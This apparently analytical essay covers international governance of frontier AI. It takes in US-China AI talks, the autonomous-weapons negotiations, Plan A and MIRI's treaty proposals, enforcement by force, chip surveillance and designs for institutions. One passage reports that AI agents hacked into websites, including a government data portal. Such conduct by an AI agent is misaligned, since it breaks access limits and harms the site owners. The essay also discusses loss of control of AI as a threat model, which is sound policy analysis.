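The claim by Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore holds up well for complete bans, though it is hard to disprove because someone can nearly always find a substitute in hindsight. It is a weaker argument against ceilings, since great powers have several times capped powerful weapons when each could keep a large force. This favours Plan A's rising shared limit over the much lower one in MIRI's draft. China might resent a ceiling that preserved an American lead, much as Japan resented the naval ratio.

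The history of weapons may also mislead. A weapon has military value only if it is useful to its owner, and navies can control their battleships. If nobody can control a superintelligent system, building it first gives a government no advantage, and the system is more like poison gas, which can blow back on the army that releases it if the wind changes. The two governments would then have no military reason to want such a system and would need no substitute for it. But they would have to believe this before building one, and neither has said that it believes this.

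### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The American government's statements on limiting AI are mixed. At a UN Security Council session in September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned that badly managed AI could endanger humanity, and OpenAI's Sam Altman warned that humanity could lose control of its future. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, rejected any centralised international control, according to The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*. Days later, AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising to monitor their models internally, have a team check that monitoring, hire outside auditors and give independent board members oversight. Trump called these promises "morally binding", meaning that no court can enforce them.

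*The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reported that Washington also planned to press the other members of the G20, the group of large economies, not to set up new AI oversight bodies. In November Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, his administration's name for AI in general.

At the same time, the United States has been talking to China. Talks in May produced no signed agreement (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) calls a September meeting the two governments' first AI dialogue, although Biden administration officials had met Chinese counterparts in Geneva in 2024. Trump and Xi Jinping then agreed at their Washington summit to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. The two governments'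 texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), are almost identical, except that the American one says "super intelligence".

An incident channel would help if, for example, an American company's agents broke into a Chinese network and Beijing needed to know quickly whether someone had ordered the break-in. OpenAI has already admitted that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asks whether the text defines an "incident" and who staffs each end of the channel. Without answers, officials might waste the first hours of an emergency deciding whom to call.

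The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. China's official news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI "under human control".

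TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained which military actions count as major or how anyone would check compliance. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises another open question, whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation. Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

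The Shenzhen understanding fits the pattern of the older treaties. Generals are a ready substitute for a machine that decides to start a war, and neither leader wants to hand that decision over. Giving up a better AI model would be much harder. "We must stay ahead," Bessent said in the same interview, and Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", as Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent*.

Trump also announced "joint guardrails" with China on 20 November, but gave no details or timetable, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He told Fox News that he would accept moderate safety rules, but not rules that destroy "trillions of dollars of value". This is still a change from September, when he publicly rejected guardrails. The United States seems willing to bargain with China as an equal, but not to accept a body with authority over both.

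### What other governments want

Twenty countries and the European Union have called for humans to keep control of AI, possibly with the help of a global oversight body. The signatories include Germany, Canada, South Africa, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States, China or India. The signatories could write rules for their own markets, but none has a frontier developer, so they cannot limit frontier training by themselves.

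In July 2025 China proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, and it generally wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), Jianyun Huang, a law researcher at Sun Yat-sen University in China, suggests how the organisation might work. States would first sign a general treaty, then add stricter protocols as they agreed on them. The organisation would set safety standards, monitor compliance, and help poorer members get technology and compute. Huang's design is not necessarily Beijing's, and it leaves out military AI, so it would not resolve Washington and Beijing's greatest worries about each other.

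The promise of technology matters to poorer countries, many of which have distrusted talk of AI safety. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, who helped negotiate a UN agreement on digital cooperation, told the podcast host Mark Leon Goldberg that some of them asked whether safety was a way to keep them from getting AI. They feared another version of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five states keep their nuclear weapons. Dwan thinks more governments now agree that they need to discuss safety.

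### The autonomous weapons talks

Talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons are a harder test of the major powers' willingness to accept limits. These weapons select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. States have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts especially cruel or indiscriminate weapons. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted in a UN committee to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and nine countries abstained, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026).

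This majority could not decide the matter, because the convention's 128 parties act by consensus. At their conference in Geneva in November, around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this (Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*). On 21 November the parties gave a group of government experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)). The experts had already agreed on some of its possible contents (News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026)), so the disagreement was largely about whether governments would bind themselves.

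The same convention banned blinding lasers in 1995, before armies had come to rely on them. Lamberth and Scharre think it is sometimes easier to ban a weapon that early. That opportunity has largely passed for autonomous weapons, since armies are already using weapons with some autonomy in Ukraine and elsewhere. In September the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. No army depends on superintelligence yet, but governments may be counting on it to win a war, which none expected of blinding lasers.

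The countries that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as others did for landmines in 1997 after talks under the same convention had produced only partial limits. The landmine treaty led many states to destroy their stocks, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the treaty after Russia invaded Ukraine, because they decided they might need landmines. A frontier AI treaty that the two leading developers did not join would restrict almost none of the training it was meant to cover.

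### Will governments wait for a disaster?

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) says that rapid progress on global AI governance may become politically possible only after a crisis. Similarly, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that he expects deadly mistakes with military AI to continue until one is bad enough to make everyone reconsider.

The Cuban Missile Crisis is the usual example of fear leading to an agreement. It ended in October 1962, and by the following August the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a hotline and signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. But fear has often failed to produce an agreement. The Baruch Plan failed even after Hiroshima, and the gas attacks of the First World War led only to a ban on using chemical weapons. Crises seem most likely to produce agreements when governments have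 already prepared something to sign or join. Syria, for example, joined the existing Chemical Weapons Convention after the Ghouta attack.

Waiting for a crisis also risks an unrecoverable disaster happening first. Suppose, using invented figures, that each year brings a 10% chance of an AI disaster that shocks governments into action and a 3% chance of one from which the world can't recover. The smaller disaster then has about a 77% chance of coming first (10 ÷ 13). If governments need another four years to write a treaty that removes the danger, the chance of avoiding an unrecoverable disaster falls to about 68% (0.77 × 0.97^4). If they have a text ready and need only one year, it is about 75%. Preparing in advance helps in this example, but most of the remaining risk comes from waiting for the first disaster.

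A crisis could also make an agreement harder to reach. Bessent blamed AI-based attacks on Chinese models and said the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. If a large attack shut down American hospitals and officials suspected China, the public might demand that the United States develop AI faster to compete. The incident channel could help if both governments believed what they heard through it.

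Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, is seeking an agreement without waiting for a catastrophe. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that the world was nearing a tipping point, and cited a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute. According to the Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the institute is "highly uncertain" but believes AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. Burnham also said there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

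Andy Burnham wants the G20 to adopt a "Manchester Compact" at its summit there in November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that it would cover human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent assessment of how companies manage risks, and public benefit. His model is Gordon Brown, who got the G20 to agree on tighter financial regulation in 2009, helped by the fact that a banking collapse had already happened. Burnham needs the consent of the United States and China, and he will probably hold private talks at this month's G20 summit in Miami rather than make any major move, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which summarises reporting by Politico.

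### Do AI agreements ignore what states want?

Some sceptics think campaigners for AI treaties start from the danger and forget to ask what governments would gain. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, calls proposals for an agreement on AI and biological weapons "disconnected from reality". He thinks any agreement on AI needs few participants, who must share a sense of threat and the view that governments must act on it. At the end of August, he judged that China and Russia were unwilling to discuss AI's risks seriously with the United States.

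The September dialogue weakens that judgement about China only slightly, because a government gives up almost nothing by talking about risks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump feels free to talk because he is confident that the United States is ahead. Chan calls an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". If he is right about Trump's motive, American interest in talks could fade if China caught up.

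Lewis also warns that China might negotiate to slow the United States. In past talks on conventional arms, he says, China proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. A limit on compute could also be one-sided, because American companies have more compute and would reach the limit first. This is a reason to examine each threshold carefully and to prefer one that would soon bind both sides. It is a weaker reason to refuse to negotiate, since China has the opposite fear, that a deal would keep it behind.

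Governments can also change their minds, as the United States did when it stopped making chemical weapons less than three years after resuming production. The American and Chinese governments both want to stay in charge of their own countries, and the Chinese Communist Party has at least as much to fear from a system that nobody controls as the White House does. An AI agreement based on that interest requires less of either government than one that depends on concern for humanity as a whole. Both must still believe that loss of control is a real danger, and in the payoff analysis, whether the two countries race can depend on that belief.

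### Starting with two countries

If the leading powers accept any limits, they will probably find it easiest to agree first with each other. Lamberth and Scharre think the Cold War made arms control easier because only two superpowers had to agree, and others could follow. Bush and Gorbachev's agreement on chemical weapons came more than two years before negotiators finished the worldwide treaty. Talks among more countries are slow even when the proposed rules require little. A UN expert group first met in 2004 to discuss behaviour in cyberspace but did not produce its 11 voluntary norms until 2015.

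The obvious objection to Washington and Beijing settling the limits alone is that other countries would have to live with rules they did not write. Developing countries that already suspect safety is an excuse would have more reason to think so. Lewis expects Russia, Europe and perhaps India to want a place in the talks. The two powers would also need help from the other countries in the chip supply chain, and from any country where a data centre might be built to avoid the limits.

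These are good reasons to open the agreement to others soon, but not to delay the first step until they join. A limit on frontier training could begin with the United States and China, which do nearly all of it. Poorer countries would have little reason to join without assurances of access. The columnist in The Indian Express suggests the reverse order, with middle powers designing an arrangement that "both giants can later join". Both efforts could proceed at the same time. For instance, Britain's AI Security Institute could publish testing standards that American and Chinese negotiators later borrow.

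A first deal between Trump and Xi would probably be a political understanding, because a treaty would need 67 votes in a full Senate. An understanding might be enough to begin with, if Lamberth and Scharre are right that reciprocity matters more than legal form. But the next president could drop it, and the present talks depend heavily on the two men. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem while they were both in charge, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Days earlier, his administration had tightened its chip controls, and China's commerce ministry threatened to respond.

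Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Their trade truce runs out on 10 January, as Al-jnaidi reports, so tariffs and rare earths may take up most of the conversation. They could still make some progress on AI by putting the Shenzhen understanding in writing, defining what counts as an incident, and naming the offices that will answer the hotline. These steps would be easier to agree on because none of them would slow either country's AI development.

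## Would AI need a stronger authority than these precedents provide?

If the United States and China agreed to limit frontier AI, some critics would call the agreement too weak, because either government could break it and a single violation might have irreversible effects. Others would say it could work only if someone monitored nearly all computing, which would require power close to that of a world government. Both groups often assume that anything short of total control would fail.

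### Would sovereign states keep such a promise?

*Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026) defends an international ban of the kind in MIRI's draft treaty. Yudkowsky thinks the ban must apply everywhere, because a superintelligence built in Iceland could kill people in any other country. He also rejects violence by individuals against AI companies, because it would be wrong and because it would not stop development everywhere, since other companies would buy the chips and carry on.

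Critics reply that international law mostly restrains governments that had no strong wish to do what it forbids. North Korea joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons anyway. In 1994 Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in return for assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022, and the other two sent weapons but no troops. Some of these critics think an AI treaty that countries could evade would be worse than none, since the most careful developers would stop while dictatorships continued in secret.

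Defenders of a treaty note that North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon 21 years after joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty may not have caused much of that delay, because North Korea also needed time to master the technology. Still, a 21-year delay would be a great success for AI, where Plan A aims for ten. Defenders add that no government thought the war in Ukraine would destroy humanity, so governments' caution there is weak evidence of how they would respond to a threat they believed could. This is reasonable, but the argument again depends on governments believing that AI is such a threat.

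In a comment on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (Mowshowitz, 2026), one Plan A author estimates about a 10% chance that a covert project will match top human experts undetected before 2040, and about a 50% chance that the deal will dissolve or seriously degrade by then. *Additional research for Plan A* says that the team's intuitions about covert projects differed and that the uncertainty is substantial. If these estimates are roughly right, an open quarrel is more likely to end the agreement than the secret cheating that some critics concentrate on.

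The risk also grows with the number of states that could build a dangerous system. Suppose each such state has a 2% chance per year of breaking the agreement before anyone can stop it. Two states would have a 67% chance of getting through ten years without a violation (0.98^20), but ten states would have only a 13% chance (0.98^100). The 2% is invented, and real violations would not be independent, but this growing risk is the best argument for an authority that limits how many states can build such systems.

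### Enforcement by air strike

Yudkowsky proposes backing the ban with military force. He distinguishes lawful force from banditry by whether people can predict and avoid it, as taxpayers can avoid prison by paying their taxes. In his example, if North Korea stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, the United States and China would tell it to shut the site down. If diplomacy failed, they would destroy the site with conventional weapons. North Korea has around 50 nuclear bombs, but he doubts it would retaliate with them.

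He wants the great powers to state this threat plainly in advance. In his account, Hitler mistook Britain's polite warnings over Poland for weakness, and Saddam Hussein made a similar mistake before invading Kuwait. That is a good argument for clear language, but clear language doesn't make a threat believable, because governments often threaten the maximum and then settle for a partial retreat.

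The threat of force is most believable against a weak state. An air strike on the United States or China could start a nuclear war, so force would mainly hold smaller countries to rules that the two largest powers kept voluntarily. A strike would also need a legal basis. The UN Charter allows force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation, which any permanent member could veto.

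Attackers also have to find the right building. Suppose intelligence agencies look at 200 suspicious sites, two of which hide illegal clusters. If they flag 90% of the sites with clusters and 5% of the others, they would flag about 12 sites, each with only a 15% chance of hiding a cluster (1.8 ÷ 11.7). Bombing on that evidence would mostly destroy innocent businesses, so inspectors would have to visit first. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 over stockpiles of chemical and biological weapons that turned out not to exist, while UN inspectors were still asking for more time.

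Force can also lead a government to hide a programme. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq put more money and people into a secret nuclear weapons programme. A government that lost a large data centre might respond by spreading its chips across many small ones.

### Does control require a surveillance state?

Other critics fear that an effective AI treaty would give its enforcers too much power. They object to the comparison between AI chips and uranium, which has only two main uses, bombs and electricity. Inspectors can track nuclear fuel without watching the people who use the electricity. AI chips do many ordinary jobs, so an authority that wanted to know whether a chip was doing something dangerous might have to look at everyone's work. A leader who already wanted to weaken democracy could use such a system to stay in office permanently. This objection is more careful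 than Thiel's remark about monitoring every keystroke, because it applies even if inspectors never leave the data centres.

Alexander answers the charge of dictatorship in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* by comparing Plan A's chip rules with American rules on controlled medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. Drug factories and pharmacies register with the government and accept inspections, and pharmacies must also guard their stock. Doctors and patients put up with extra forms and occasional shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14 and most people never notice the rules. Chip rules would fall on fewer and larger businesses, namely chip factories, buyers such as Google, and data centres. He guesses that chips would cost a few percent more, and that the chip industry's regulatory burden would rise from about average for an American industry to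 about the 95th percentile.

He also argues that people already accept more intrusive monitoring. Banks know what their customers buy. About a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to tell the police about a ChatGPT user, and the company decided not to. Months later, the user killed eight people in Canada.

Alexander concedes that the plan has real drawbacks, including a ban on new open-weight models, though he doubts that companies would still give models away in 2030 if each cost $10 billion to train. Governments might also have to cap or tax phones and computers if factories were on course to make about twice as many as today, which would happen in the mid-2030s at present growth rates. The limits would last until manufacturers had redesigned the chips so that they couldn't train AI. Some computer owners would object more to the redesign than to a cap or tax, because it would limit what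 they could do with their own machines.

The medicine comparison works well for the supply of chips but less well for their use. Pharmacies record each patient's purchases in a database that doctors can search, and Plan A would likewise monitor much of what people do with AI. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, points out that taps on data-centre cables could give governments readable copies of users' requests. Plan A promises that some consumer services will keep no data, but according to the critique, it caps these at the equivalent of 100,000 H100s worldwide. Another 100 million would have a weaker guarantee, and up to 100 billion would have none. If operators used all of that capacity, the full guarantee would cover about one chip in a million, and the weaker one about one in a thousand.

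A co-author of the plan replied that it would still work if it allowed far more private computing and dropped the open-weight ban, and thinks surveillance would be worse if a few companies or governments won an unrestricted race. Even if that is true, the critic's main point still holds, because each government has strong reasons to stop the other from cheating on compute but no such reason to make the other respect its own citizens' privacy. They could easily adopt the plan without its privacy protections. The sealed checking rooms described earlier would help, because they release only a short result, but governments would have to build them to protect users as well as state secrets.

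Mowshowitz thinks the argument depends on whether superintelligence is coming. He has noticed that people who equate chip controls with dictatorship mostly doubt that it is, and he agrees that Plan A would be a large mistake if superintelligence were not coming before 2050. He compares the restrictions with those that democracies accepted during the Covid pandemic. The lockdowns did end, which supports him, but governments could see infections falling, and it would be harder to tell when AI had become safe enough to lift the controls.

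### If the compute needed keeps falling

Alexander's reply holds only if dangerous training needs a lot of hardware. He cites an estimate that a frontier training run on ordinary devices would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, but that estimate is based on today's algorithms. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the rate used earlier, the compute needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of about 59,000 (3^10) over the ten years that Plan A is meant to gain. A run that takes 10^26 FLOP today would then take about 1.7 × 10^21, which 16 H100s could finish in about three days. On ordinary devices, it would take one or two of every million phones and computers in the world.

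At that point, the better comparison would be drugs that people can make at home. Alexander blames the ban on cocaine for no-knock raids and stop-and-frisk searches, the kind of policing he says chip rules would avoid.

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario, is meant to slow algorithmic progress as well as the growth of compute. In a forum discussion, one participant argued that this is feasible because about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing. Another thought that a few researchers would probably find and publish a far more efficient method, and wanted penalties for sharing such knowledge, like those the United States has long had for military radar. A third, who had helped write the plan, was reluctant because limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Secrecy could also undermine the agreement, because if only Washington and Beijing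 knew how to build a superintelligence on modest hardware, each could do so without the other noticing.

So Alexander is right about 2026 and probably about the next several years. If algorithms kept improving at the old rate, governments would eventually have to choose between letting small groups build very capable systems and monitoring small computers and their users. Plan A is less likely to face this choice than a permanent ban because it is meant to end. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Plan A holds that people can delay superintelligence but not prevent it. A halt lasting decades, as in MIRI's draft treaty, would probably force the choice before it ended.

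### Five designs, from the least central power to the most

| Design | Who decides | Who enforces | Who can leave | What limits its power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regime complex | The members of each body | Mostly national governments | Any state, one body at a time | No body is above the others |
| Framework convention with protocols | The parties, one protocol at a time | National governments, with any inspectors a protocol provides | Any party, usually after notice | A protocol binds only states that accept it |
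| Two-power agreement with inspections | Washington and Beijing | Each against the other | Either, at the price of its newer chips | Each can hurt the other |
| Treaty backed by force | The great powers that sign it | Their armed forces | States can leave the treaty but not escape the ban | Force is a last resort, against unmonitored data centres |
| International monopoly on the most advanced AI | The organisation's board | The organisation, with its members' help | Members, if the charter allows, but without the technology | The charter, and members' control of money and sites |

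A regime complex, meaning a set of overlapping institutions, requires governments to give up the least sovereignty and is the closest to what exists now. Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, see several advantages in this arrangement. Each institution can do a different job and choose suitable members, and governments can start without a treaty. Climate policy works this way, with a general convention, a scientific panel, several funds and various smaller clubs. The drawbacks are gaps between institutions and forum shopping, in which a government chooses whichever body suits it. For frontier AI the gaps are the greater worry, because many institutions could publish good advice without any of them being responsible for detecting a banned training run.

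A framework convention gives the institutions a common starting point. States first sign a general treaty and later add protocols with detailed duties. To protect the ozone layer, governments adopted the Vienna Convention in 1985, which required no cuts in CFCs, and two years later the Montreal Protocol, which did. The climate convention of 1992 was less successful, since the United States never ratified its first protocol. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, think a framework convention may be the most workable option for AI, but warn that many earlier ones achieved little. They recommend a hybrid with a wide scope and firm duties from the start on issues where states already agree. Speed remains a problem, because at the rate used above, the compute needed for a given ability would fall ninefold in even the two years between Vienna and Montreal.

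Under the two-power agreement, each country would give up more sovereignty, though only to its rival. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo wants progress to be reversible, so that if the deal collapses, each side can destroy the computing power the other has added since signing. As Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* explains, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and American chips would need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running. Without these measures, the chips accumulated during the deal could fuel a sudden race if it ended.

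This arrangement needs no authority above the two states, but they still have to settle disputes. In Plan A's scenario, American officials want to ban a new training method that Chinese officials consider safe, and the two presidents threaten each other until one gives way. The plan's critic asks whether it amounts to "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". WTO rules were meant to replace such contests with a procedure. The critic also notes that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas experts would disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous. One side might even pull the switch for an unrelated reason, such as because it depended less on AI chips than its rival did.

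The author who replied said that loosely structured talks would still improve on the status quo, and invited better ideas. An obvious one is to borrow the WTO's panels, which could at least decide whether a discrepancy in the records was an accounting error. Both sides would keep their switches for anything worse.

If two powers reached a deal and then pressed everyone else to stay below their level, the result would resemble what Emery-Xu and colleagues call NPT+, which combines non-proliferation with rules on how states may use the technology. They consider it the only multilateral option with a strong precedent for powerful military technologies, though they suspect it would work less well for AI than it has for nuclear weapons. They also want governments to reconsider an international monopoly, which many scholars and officials favoured early in the nuclear age. Monitoring could be less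 invasive under a monopoly, presumably because any large training run outside the single authorised project would be illegal, whatever its purpose. They conclude that it is too soon to tell which approach is most feasible.

The Baruch Plan shows how much sovereignty states might have to give up to a monopoly. It would have prevented permanent members of the Security Council from vetoing punishment for violations. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* proposes a version of the plan for AI, in which an organisation would control computing resources and at first make decisions as the European Coal and Steel Community did. From 1952, the Community's High Authority could issue binding decisions on the coal and steel industries of six countries.

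The Coal and Steel Community is probably the best historical example for anyone who fears that limited institutions grow, because it was the first step towards the European Union. In 1964 its court, which by then also served the wider European Economic Community, ruled that European law overrides conflicting national law, although the treaties had not said so. But every member ratified each new treaty, and Britain was able to leave in 2020. The EU also relies on national officials to carry out most of its decisions and has no army of its own. An organisation that owned the world's most capable AI might need far fewer people to cooperate with it, so the ordinary ways of resisting a government, such as strikes and refusals to obey, could stop working. An AI monopoly would therefore need stronger limits than the EU has, and need them before it built anything powerful.

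### Keeping an agency from becoming a government

A narrow mandate is the simplest protection. An agency empowered only to count chips and check large training runs would have no authority to regulate what chatbots say about politics. But if the founding treaty fixes the compute thresholds, they will soon be out of date, and if it lets the agency act against "dangerous AI" in general, almost anything could qualify. A reasonable compromise would let the agency lower a compute threshold within limits set in the treaty, but require the parties' consent before it covered a new kind of activity, such as research papers or consumer hardware.

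Splitting an agency's powers makes them harder to abuse. OPCW inspectors gather evidence, a council of states judges it, and governments decide on any punishment, so nobody can accuse, convict and punish a country alone. But each step takes time and gives a guilty state's friends a chance to help it, which benefited Syria for years. MIRI's draft sets a 30-day limit on urgent threshold changes, and a similar limit could be useful for orders to pause suspicious training runs. An order would take effect at once and lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. A mistaken order would then delay a developer by a month, which is much easier to put right than the mistaken bombing of a data centre.

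The right to withdraw lets a state escape an agency that oversteps its mandate, and should make the agency's officials cautious. But a state could also comply until it was ready to break the limits, then leave lawfully. If an AI treaty required 90 days' notice, as the chemical weapons treaty does, a government could collect 100,000 chips in declared data centres, give notice, and finish a run of 10^26 FLOP about a month after leaving. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Plan A handles this better than most treaties because a state that left would lose the chips it had gained under the deal. A less drastic rule could require the state to arrange continued inspection of those chips, or send them abroad, before its withdrawal took effect.

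Under national enforcement, if a company in Texas breaks an AI limit, American officers investigate it instead of foreign police, and an American judge hears the case under a constitution that restricts searches. This works when a company cheats, but if the government itself cheats, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons programme, national police will not investigate. Other states can then use only the inspections and penalties that the treaty provides.

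These limits protect states from an international agency but do little to protect citizens from their own governments. A treaty that required every advanced chip to go to a licensed data centre would make it easier for a national leader to cut off an opposition party's computing or read its requests, even if the international agency had only a small staff and no police. Such a treaty is less likely to produce Thiel's world state than two or more national governments with much tighter control over computing at home. Preventing that would take domestic law, such as rules requiring officials to get a warrant before reading anyone's requests and a right to challenge the loss of a licence in court. The treaty could help by making these protections a condition of access to shared chips, but China's government would probably refuse to let foreigners judge how it treats its critics.
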